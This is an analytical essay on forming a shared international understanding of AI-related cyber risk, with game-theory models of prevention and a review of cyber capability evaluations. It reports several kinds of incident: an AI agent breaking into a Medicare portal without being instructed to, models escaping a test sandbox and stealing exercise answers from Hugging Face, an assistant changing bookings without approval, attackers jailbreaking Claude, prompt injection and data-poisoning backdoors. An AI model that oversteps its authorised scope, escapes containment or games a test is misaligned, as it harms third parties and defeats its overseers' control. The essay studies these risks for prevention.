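# Building a shared international understanding of AI-related cyber risks as a basis for prevention

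## What the risks are and what it means to understand them in common

People use artificial intelligence (AI) both to break into computer systems and to defend them. AI systems are also software that attackers can break into. AI-cyber risk is the chance of harm from AI used in cyber attacks, from attacks on AI systems, or from AI agents that break into systems without being instructed to. An agent here is an AI model that works in a loop, using software tools and taking many steps towards a goal with little human input.

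Networks and the programs and models that run on them cross borders, so a government that wants to prevent AI-related cyber harm often needs other governments and foreign companies to act as well. This is why there is interest in a shared assessment, which states what a risk is, how likely it is and how serious it is. Several parties accept the assessment as a basis for action, and it also records where they disagree. The Paris Peace Forum argues in *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) that the evidence needed for such a consensus, above all on actual misuse, does not yet exist. Even with better evidence, the parties would have to be clear about which risk they were assessing.

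### Three kinds of risk

The most familiar kind of risk is attackers using AI. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed a group using its programming tool to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

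AI systems can also be the target of attacks. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a document that contains hidden text instructing the assistant to reveal confidential information. The assistant may follow the hidden text instead of the employee. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, makes it a priority for joint work between countries. The essay gives similar weight to poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that as few as 250 malicious documents could give models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can later trigger.

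AI agents sometimes carry out attacks that nobody intended. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set an agent to research public spending on medicines. According to emails and messages released in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

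These kinds of risk overlap. In Anthropic's case, the attackers first had to trick Claude, so they split the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. They attacked an AI system so that they could use it to attack others. The distinction is still worth keeping because different parties are best placed to prevent each kind of harm. A government can threaten a foreign spy agency with consequences, but that does nothing about an AI agent that a research team has left running. In that case, the developer is the one to persuade.

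### How an attack unfolds, and who sees which part of it

Most intrusions follow the same outline. The attacker finds a flaw, such as a programming error or an exposed password, and uses it to get into one machine. The attacker then moves from that machine to others, collecting passwords and permissions, and finally does damage, for example by copying secrets, locking files for ransom or shutting equipment down. An exploit is a working method for using a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

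A case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 followed this sequence twice. The company was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. It ran them in an isolated environment with one narrow opening, an intermediary program called Artifactory that let the models install software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a zero-day in Artifactory, exploited it, and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data, and a likely place to find the answers to the exercises. In one instance they combined stolen credentials with further zero-days to run their own commands on its servers, and they took the answers from its database.

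OpenAI had told the models to attack something, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this is a less clear example of uninstructed intrusion than the Medicare case. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, cautioned that OpenAI had deliberately left off, for the test, the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. This affects any conclusion drawn from the case.

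A software maker fixes a flaw by writing a correction, called a patch, that every user then has to install. Artifactory is another company's product, and any other customer running the same version, in any country, would have had the same flaw until it installed the maker's patch. One flaw in widely used software therefore exposes many countries at once. The same program may run in ministries, hospitals and power companies on several continents, and an exploit that works against one copy will often work against the rest.

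A patch also reveals where the flaw was to anyone who compares the corrected program with the old one. The Paris Peace Forum reports that attackers increasingly use AI models to turn patches into exploits, and that the time between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk from weeks to days or hours. A country whose hospitals install patches slowly may therefore be in more danger after a flaw is disclosed than before. A backdoor in an open-weight AI model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to run) may also spread to products that others build on it.

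No single party watches an attack from beginning to end. The Paris Peace Forum describes the division among companies and police as follows:

- AI developers see what people ask their models to do, but little of whether the attempt led to a break-in. They lose almost all of that view once they publish a model's weights.
- Security firms see the break-in, some through network traffic and others through the behaviour of individual devices. They usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.
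- Police see the crimes, mostly scams, phishing, extortion and ransomware. INTERPOL, which connects national forces, finds it hard to separate AI's contribution from the rest of a criminal scheme.

Governments and international bodies also have partial views. States with strong AI industries can question the leading developers based there and may test models before release. Other states see mainly what happens on their own networks, and sometimes miss even that. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare intrusion from the company whose agent had carried it out. International bodies hear from many countries but learn mostly what those countries choose to report.

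### The parts of a risk judgement

Calling a cyber risk serious involves judging who might act, what they can do, what is vulnerable, how likely the event is within a stated period, and how bad it would be. The first three judgements inform the estimate of likelihood. Severity is somewhat separate, because even a disastrous event can be very unlikely.

The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence about what models can do, but much weaker evidence about how likely such an event is in ordinary use, because safeguards were missing. Severity also varies widely within a single kind of risk. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had approved none of this. In both this case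 and the Medicare intrusion, an agent reached its goal in a way that nobody had authorised, but the harm in the gym case was limited to a place in a class.

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) was an early attempt to break the risk into its parts, and it drew on security firms, researchers and police. These experts expected AI to make attacks faster and more frequent and to bring in less skilled attackers. They expected attackers' intentions, their targets and the damage from each attack to stay largely the same, at least in the short term. On this view, total harm still grows because there are more attacks. The analysis covered only deliberate misuse, however, and the agent in the Medicare case had no hostile purpose, so the list of possible actors now has to include a company's own research software.

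Two governments can agree on how severe a cyberattack would be and differ on how likely it is without noticing. Suppose both expect that an attack on a national payment system would cost 10 billion dollars, but the first puts the chance at 1 in 100 per year and the second at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year for the first government and 10 million for the second. Both could sign a statement calling the attack a grave threat without noticing this tenfold difference.

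Something similar happened in the UN working group that preceded the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on the security of information and communications technologies. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* recounts that the group's final report, adopted by consensus, noted that AI models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, so the members agreed on what attackers can do. The European Union and several developing countries also wanted to give emerging AI threats priority. The United States and Israel opposed discussing the subject in depth, arguing that it lay outside the mandates of the group and its successor. Their objection was about the forum, so it does not show whether they thought the threat less likely or less severe than the others did.

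### Four levels of agreement

A common understanding among governments can mean agreement at any of four levels, the lowest of which is agreement on words. Even this is incomplete. The Paris Peace Forum finds no agreed standard for marking a cyber incident as AI-related, so two countries that count such incidents may be counting different things. Rice and Lindsey Curtet preferred "adversarial use" of AI to the more usual "malicious use", partly because malice requires someone to establish intent. According to a UN transcript, the opening speaker at a side event of the Global Mechanism's first plenary listed AI for cyber security, misuse of AI by adversaries and the security of AI systems, but did not list agents that intrude unprompted as a separate category.

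Word choice can also shift responsibility. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal described a "security vulnerability". SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that an agent had "infiltrated" a government website. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first points to a fault in an Australian server and the second to the conduct of an American company's product.

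A shared understanding also requires agreement on the facts, which depends on who has told whom. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August 2026, almost two months after it happened, but it did not notify the Australian agency that runs the portal until 10 September, about a month later. Information Age reports that the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The known facts also change as investigations proceed. OpenAI first attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to a combination of models, but later specified that one internal research model had mainly driven it. Governments relying on different accounts would, in good faith, have slightly different understandings of what happened.

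Parties with the same facts may still disagree about how likely and how severe a risk is. The third level is a shared judgement of both, which a shared assessment aims to provide. This judgement does not require unanimity. An assessment that records that most parties expect an event within two years, while two consider it a remote possibility, is more informative than one worded vaguely enough for everyone to sign.

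The highest level is common knowledge that the judgement is shared. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, two friends, Anna and Ben, meet every Friday at the same café. Each hears separately that the café has closed and that its regulars now go to the one across the road. Both know where to go, but Anna does not know that Ben has heard, so she may wait for him outside the old café, and Ben may do the same for her. If Anna sends Ben a message about the change and he reads it but does not reply, he knows that she has heard, but she still cannot be sure that he has. If they had read the notice on the door together, the change would have been common knowledge between them.

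OpenAI's notification to Australia was like the message without a reply. The company emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency began to deal with it. Even after officials confirmed the flaw, government staff worried in the released messages that OpenAI might announce the intrusion before they were ready. Albanese's press conference on 24 September ended that uncertainty. From then on, each side knew about the intrusion, knew that the other knew, and knew that the public did too.

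A press conference can make an event common knowledge more easily than a declaration can make a judgement common knowledge. Three days earlier, Coker notes, Australia and 21 other countries had signed a joint statement calling for global oversight of AI development and guardrails on it. The statement made it common knowledge that all 22 had called for these things. But they may have held different views of how likely or how severe an AI-enabled attack was, since a government can sign such a call out of alarm, caution or courtesy to its allies. A shared judgement can become common knowledge only if the public text states the likelihood and severity plainly enough that a government that disagreed would have had reason to object.

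## When agreement on a risk gives states a reason to prevent it

Governments that agree on a risk, and know that they agree, may still do nothing about it. A government will usually pay for prevention only if it has a prevention incentive, meaning that its own costs and benefits give it a reason to stop a harm before it happens. Much of the interest in shared assessments rests on the assumption that agreement creates this incentive. Economists and political scientists have modeled airline security, arms races and climate negotiations, and found that agreement does so only under certain conditions.

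### Two states with connected networks

An airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline. In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. It was in a bag from Malta that had passed through Frankfurt and London Heathrow without being inspected at either airport. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models such cases. In the model, screening is worth less to an airline when other airlines do not screen, because it removes only part of the danger. The paper extends the argument to computer networks, where an intruder who gets into one poorly protected machine can often reach the rest.

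To apply the model to states, suppose that states A and B have closely connected networks, and that each can secure its own systems for 17 million dollars a year. An unsecured state has a 20 per cent chance each year of a direct break-in that causes a loss of 100 million dollars (p = 0.2). There is also a 25 per cent chance that attackers will pass through it into its neighbour's systems and cause the same loss there (q = 0.25). Securing a network stops direct attacks but not those that come through the neighbour, and a second break-in in the same year adds no further damage.

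If both states secure their systems, each pays 17 and loses nothing. If only A does, A pays 17 and still expects to lose 25 through B, a total of 42. B spends nothing and expects to lose 20, all from direct attacks. If neither does, each expects to lose 20 to direct attacks. In the 80 per cent of years without a direct break-in, each also faces the 25 per cent chance of a break-in through its neighbour, which adds 20, for a total of 40.

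| Expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars | B secures its systems | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A secures its systems | A 17, B 17 | A 42, B 20 |
| A does not | A 20, B 42 | A 40, B 40 |

If A expects B to secure its systems, A does the same, because that costs it 17 instead of 20. If A expects B not to, A doesn't either, because securing its systems would cost it 42 instead of 40. B reasons in the same way. There are therefore two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both states secure their systems and each bears a cost of 17. In the other, neither does and each bears a cost of 40. Both states would prefer the first. They agree completely about the risk in both outcomes, so agreement alone does not determine which one they reach.

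In this example q is higher than p because attackers can pass through a country's machines without damaging that country, but Kunreuther and Heal assume in their computer version that q is no higher than p. Lowering q to 0.2 does not change the result. A state then compares 17 with 20 if its neighbour is secure, and 37 with 36 if it is not.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described the same trap in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, using a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but each will stay only if he thinks the others will. He may fear that another hunter has not understood the situation, or will run after the first rabbit he sees. Voicing this fear makes matters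 worse, because the others then have more reason to expect him to leave.

### How beliefs change the outcome

Disagreement about likelihood alone can prevent action. Suppose A puts the yearly chance of a direct break-in at 0.1 and B still puts it at 0.2. By A's estimate, leaving its systems unsecured costs 10 if B secures its own and 32.5 if B does not. Securing them would cost 17 or 42 respectively, so A does nothing in either case. If B knows this, it does nothing either, because by its own estimate securing its systems would cost 42 and leaving them unsecured would cost 40. A shared assessment would help here, because persuading A to accept the higher figure would restore the outcome in which both act.

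However, even A, the sceptical state, would gain from a binding agreement. By its own estimate, A pays 17 million if both states secure their systems and loses 32.5 million if neither does. It will not act voluntarily, because once B is secure, A can save 7 million by not spending. B would secure its systems if it could count on A to do the same. If B shared A's lower estimate, the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by holding back whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both acted. Whether or not B shares that estimate, both states expect to gain if both act, so they could sign an enforceable agreement without settling their dispute about the likelihood.

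Now suppose that both accept 0.2 but each doubts that the other will act. Let r be A's estimate of the chance that B will secure its systems. A's expected cost is 42 − 25r if it secures its own and 40 − 20r if it does not. These are equal when r is 0.4, so A acts only if it thinks B is at least 40 per cent likely to act. B needs the same confidence in A. Common knowledge matters because two governments that read the same assessment in private cannot tell whether the other was convinced. A public commitment helps only if it makes the other government more confident that action will follow.

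The level of risk that the states agree on also matters. If both put p at 0.3, securing costs 17 against 30 when the neighbour is secure, and 42 against 47.5 when it is not. Each then acts regardless of what it expects from the other. With the other figures unchanged, a shared estimate leads to the following choices:

| Shared estimate of p | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | Does not secure its systems, even if the other does |
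| From 0.17 to about 0.23 | Secures its systems if it is confident enough that the other will |
| Above about 0.23 | Secures its systems whatever the other does |

If two governments agreed on an estimate of 0.15, neither would have a reason to act alone, even though securing both networks would save each of them about 19 million a year. Agreement is most useful when it moves a state's estimate across one of these boundaries.

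A state may also gain something from weak security. Its own hackers may use flaws in common software to spy on other countries, and they lose that access if everyone installs the patch. Suppose that keeping the flaws unpatched is worth 4 million a year to each state. With p back at 0.2, leaving systems unsecured now costs 16 instead of 20 when the neighbour is secure, and 36 instead of 40 when it is not. Securing them costs 17 or 42, so neither state does it, however fully they agree on the danger. The result would be the same if only one state had such hackers, because the other would expect it to leave its systems unsecured and would do the same. A high enough shared risk can still outweigh the hackers' gain, and at p = 0.3 both states secure their systems.

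The shortfall that keeps a state from acting can be small compared with the losses. In the original example, a state that expects no help from its neighbour is only 2 million short of having a reason to act. Kunreuther and Heal derive the smallest fine or subsidy that would make every party invest, which in this example is anything above 2 million. Including the hackers' gain raises that threshold to 6 million. Jervis makes the related point that the less a state loses when others fail to cooperate, the more easily it can trust them.

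### More states, and different kinds of protection

Real networks connect far more than two countries. Kunreuther and Heal found that adding participants affects airline security and computer security very differently. A bomb in a transferred bag can explode only once, so the chance that it ends up on any particular plane falls as the number of airlines grows. A computer virus can damage one machine and then all the others, so the incentive to protect a machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

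Suppose there are ten states with the figures above, and each unsecured state has a separate 25 per cent chance of passing on a loss to each of the others. A state with nine unsecured neighbours then has a 7.5 per cent chance that none of them passes on a loss. Securing its own systems makes a difference only in that case, so it is worth 1.5 million a year, compared with 15 million when there was one unsecured neighbour. Each state also needs more confidence that the others will act. If security costs 17 million a year, a state has to think each of the other nine is about 93 per cent likely to act, compared with 40 per cent when it had a single neighbour.

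A core group can change this if protection is cheap enough. If protection cost 10 instead of 17, a state would join once no more than two others remained unsecured, so seven committed states would bring in the remaining three without pressure. At a cost of 17, each state would join only after all nine others had, so a smaller core group would not bring in the rest.

Some forms of protection do not spread in this way, and Kunreuther and Heal give vaccination as one example. If people can catch a disease only from each other, each person has less reason to get vaccinated once everyone else has done so. Similarly, the owner of a network that could be infected only by other networks could save money by relying on everyone else's precautions.

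Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a more general account of why incentives differ. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer added weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, and best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. People tend to provide too little of any public good, but Hirshleifer showed that this problem is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in the laboratory.

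Someone who contributes less to a weakest-link good loses along with everyone else, while someone who waits for another party to provide a best-shot good may benefit without contributing. Cyber defence involves both kinds of good. Finding a flaw and writing a patch is close to a best-shot good, because one competent team can do it for the whole world. Installing the patch is closer to a weakest-link good when networks are connected. A government that fully accepts the danger may therefore have good reason to patch its own ministries but leave the search for flaws to a richer country.

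### Knowing how much is enough

Governments rarely know exactly what protection costs and achieves, although the states in the examples so far do. One of the best-known experiments on this problem found that uncertainty about how much effort is needed can be far more damaging than uncertainty about how bad the harm would be.

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Each could buy poker chips for the common good, up to ten at €0.10 apiece and up to ten more at €1 apiece. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone suffered a further loss, which represented a catastrophe. Before buying, each student proposed a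 group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. The researchers did not tell the students that the game was about climate change.

Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Chips needed | Loss per person if the group fell short | Average chips bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
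| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 9 of 10 groups had no chance of avoiding it |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 7 of 10 groups had no chance of avoiding it |

The remaining four groups had at most a 20 per cent chance of escaping. A spinning wheel set the number of chips needed, and all four lost.

The prices explain the collapse. When a group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members have bought 15 each, the last member can spend €6 to avoid losing €15. When the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range raises the chance of safety by only one percentage point. That increase is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets back the 5 cents that every chip returns, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten members together, so everyone would like the group to buy more but would rather someone else paid.

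Uncertainty also made the students less likely to keep their promises. When they knew how many chips were needed, 98 per cent bought at least as many as they had pledged. When they did not know, they proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but at least three-quarters bought fewer than they had pledged.

Later experiments support parts of this result. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would cooperate when uncertainty about the threshold was small but not when it exceeded a certain level. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that four in ten groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment avoided catastrophe when the threshold range was 145 to 155 chips, but none did when it was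 140 to 160 or wider.

Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a longer game with 240 people in groups of six at an Australian university. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay enough into a common account to prevent a loss. The average chance of success was 90 per cent when players knew that they needed 120 dollars, and 42 per cent when the amount needed could be between 0 and 240. Some groups received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between 108 and 132. They paid more in the second half, and their chance rose to 61 per cent, although with only ten groups in each version the rise could be due to luck. A vaguer warning, of 84 to 156, did not help. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the full 132 that guaranteed they would avoid the loss.

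*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports an experiment in Vienna that closely followed the original design but produced a different result. When contributions were added together, uncertainty about the threshold had little effect. Groups had a 60 per cent chance of success with a known threshold and 50 per cent with an uncertain one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Vienna participants mostly kept their pledges, and they had not played the practice rounds in which the Magdeburg students could watch how others behaved. The more expensive contributions also cost half as much as in Magdeburg. The researchers could not say for certain why their result differed from the original.

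Carlsson and colleagues did find a very large effect under a weakest-link rule, which required every member to reach the threshold individually. The success rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the threshold became uncertain. Average contributions hardly changed, but a minority gave too little and nobody else could make up the shortfall. Pledges were especially valuable under this rule. When the threshold was known, 30 per cent of groups succeeded before members could make pledges and 90 per cent afterwards. Hirshleifer's weakest-link goods may therefore reduce the temptation to free-ride, but they leave a group very exposed to a single member's doubt or error.

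The most useful lesson for cyber risk is that governments may be able to cooperate while disputing whether an attack on hospitals would cost one billion dollars or two, but will find it harder if nobody can say how quickly hospitals must install patches to be reasonably safe. Given the Vienna result, this lesson applies mainly where protection depends on every participant, as it often does in connected networks.

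The percentages from these games do not apply directly to cyber risk. Most cyber losses have no single threshold, since each secured network prevents some harm whatever the others do, and much of that benefit goes to the state that paid for it. A self-spreading attack may be an exception, because it dies out if enough machines have the patch and spreads widely if too few do. The students also knew the exact range of possible thresholds and could see one another's pledges, and in the Australian game they saw every payment, whereas a government often cannot see whether its neighbour has patched its systems. No player in these games profited from another player's loss, but a state's hackers can profit from another state's losses.

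### When clearer knowledge makes a danger more attractive

Jervis's article is best known for the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. People can usually protect their homes without threatening others, for example by putting bars on the windows. But before the First World War, the fleet Britain needed to protect its shipping could also threaten any country with a coast, trade or colonies. Britain regarded its own navy as defensive and Germany's as a weapon aimed at Britain.

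According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Even states that want to keep things as they are will behave like aggressors if attack is easier and the preparations look alike. If defence is easier and the preparations look different, a state can protect itself without frightening others, and they will notice if it starts to prepare an attack.

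Installing patches is purely defensive, but a government can use an AI model that finds software flaws either to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it intends. Whether attackers have the advantage probably differs between countries. When attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, a country that updates its systems the same day is much safer than one that takes a month.

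One objection to the idea of a shared assessment is that a report describing a dangerous capability clearly enough to alarm governments may also persuade them to acquire it. In its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic warned defenders that an AI model could do most of the work of such an operation, and any intelligence agency that read the account learned this too.

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on bombers and missiles that an enemy could destroy before launch. Jervis argues that those years would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. The same understanding later helped persuade both sides to replace the vulnerable weapons, which made both countries safer.

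In 1914, European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, when trenches and machine guns actually gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The effect of a shared assessment therefore depends partly on its findings. It gives governments a reason to adopt any defences it shows to be effective, but it may encourage attacks if it shows that they are easy.

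A single report can both strengthen and weaken states' reasons to secure their systems. Suppose a joint assessment persuades A and B that the chance of a direct break-in is 0.25 instead of 0.2. This alone would lead each to secure its systems whatever the other did. But suppose the report also convinces them that unpatched flaws are worth 4 million a year to their own hackers. If its neighbour is secure, each state then faces an expected cost of 17 million a year if it secures its systems and 21 million if it does not. If its neighbour is not secure, the figures are 42 million and 39.75 million. The two states are back in the stag hunt, where each acts only if it trusts the other to act too.

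Governments that assess a rivalry separately may also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would. Officials from both countries writing together would have found that option harder to leave out.

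The main reply to the objection is that some harms give no government an advantage. Criminals who lock hospital records for ransom can strike any country with money to pay. An AI agent that breaks into systems without being told to serves no state's purpose, and another such agent may enter the networks of the country where it was built. A more accurate understanding of these harms does not show governments a weapon they would want to use.

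The reply is weaker for crime than it first appears. Criminals and spies often use the same flaws, so a patch that keeps out one also keeps out the other, and a state that values its hackers' access still has a reason to delay patching. A government may also tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. The reply works better for uncontrolled agents, because a developer can restrict its research software's internet access without depriving any intelligence agency of a useful flaw.

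Even then, the party that pays for the precaution may not be the one that suffers without it. OpenAI ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, but Australia had to deal with the intrusion. Kunreuther and Heal consider making those who pass on a loss pay for it. In the two-state example, a state that had to compensate a secure neighbour would face a cost of 45 for doing nothing, so it would choose to pay 17 to avoid it. But the rule works only if investigators can establish where the harm came from. Kunreuther and Heal note that after Lockerbie, forensic experts took many months to identify the bag and trace its route.

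## Measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations

In the two-state example, each government needed to estimate the chance of a break-in, which depends partly on what attackers can do. When attackers use an AI model, researchers can measure some of this in advance through a capability evaluation, in which they give the model a hacking task in a closed environment and record how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and AI developers and private testing firms run their own evaluations. The results show what a model can do under test conditions, which is only one input to an estimate of the chance of a break-in.

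### How testers build an evaluation

Designing a test starts with a threat model, a description of the attack that worries the testers: who the attacker is, what access they start with and what they want. In The Last Ones, a test described in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attacker already has a way into the network of a small, poorly defended company and wants to take over the whole network. The test measures how well the AI model can do this without human help. It does not directly measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, because no group of people attempts the same attack without AI for comparison.

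The testers then turn the threat model into a task. The simplest kind is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these challenges into four levels. The easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need ten or more years of experience. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

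Other tasks use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. ExploitGym, the set of exercises that OpenAI was running when its models broke into Hugging Face, has 898 flaws in V8, in the core of the Linux operating system and in other programs. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how these tests and about a dozen others are scored.

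The testers must also decide what the model may use. They connect it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results, and they set a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute often allows 2.5 million tokens for a single challenge and 100 million for a range. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was still improving at the 100 million token limit, so it may have failed some tasks only because the budget ran out.

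Scoring choices can greatly change a result. The AI Security Institute reports how often a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI gives a model up to 16 attempts on its own cyber ranges and counts a pass if any of them works. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five scores 20 per cent by the first method and, if the attempts are independent, has a 97 per cent chance of a pass by the second. Testers can also give partial credit. They count the steps a model completes on The Last Ones, and they use a scale of 16 abilities on ExploitBench, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes on the target.

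A test score affects decisions only if someone has settled what follows from it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "Critical" in cybersecurity requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. A model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated its earlier models no higher than "High". OODAloop reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first to be rated Critical.

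Anthropic made a similar decision through a less formal process. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons the company gave the model to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally.

### From 32 steps to a doubling time

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level single challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

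Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished the range in six of ten runs. Luck could account for much of that difference. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten runs. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower. It had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to the equipment, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

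The ranges were easier to attack than most important real-world targets. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

To compare models over several years, the institute uses a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since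 late 2024 to 4.7 months. Over a year, the time horizon would increase by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

The second estimate holds up fairly well under some simple checks. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for general software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The estimate is weakest for the longest tasks. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit, so the tests could not establish the longest task it can manage.

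### Exploiting flaws and finding them

To use a new flaw, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit for it. Governments need to know which of these two steps AI is making easier. If models mainly help write exploits, the most urgent job is to patch known flaws quickly. If they also find many more flaws, even a fully patched system is at greater risk.

Epoch AI looked at the two skills separately. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other commentators had relied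 on tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

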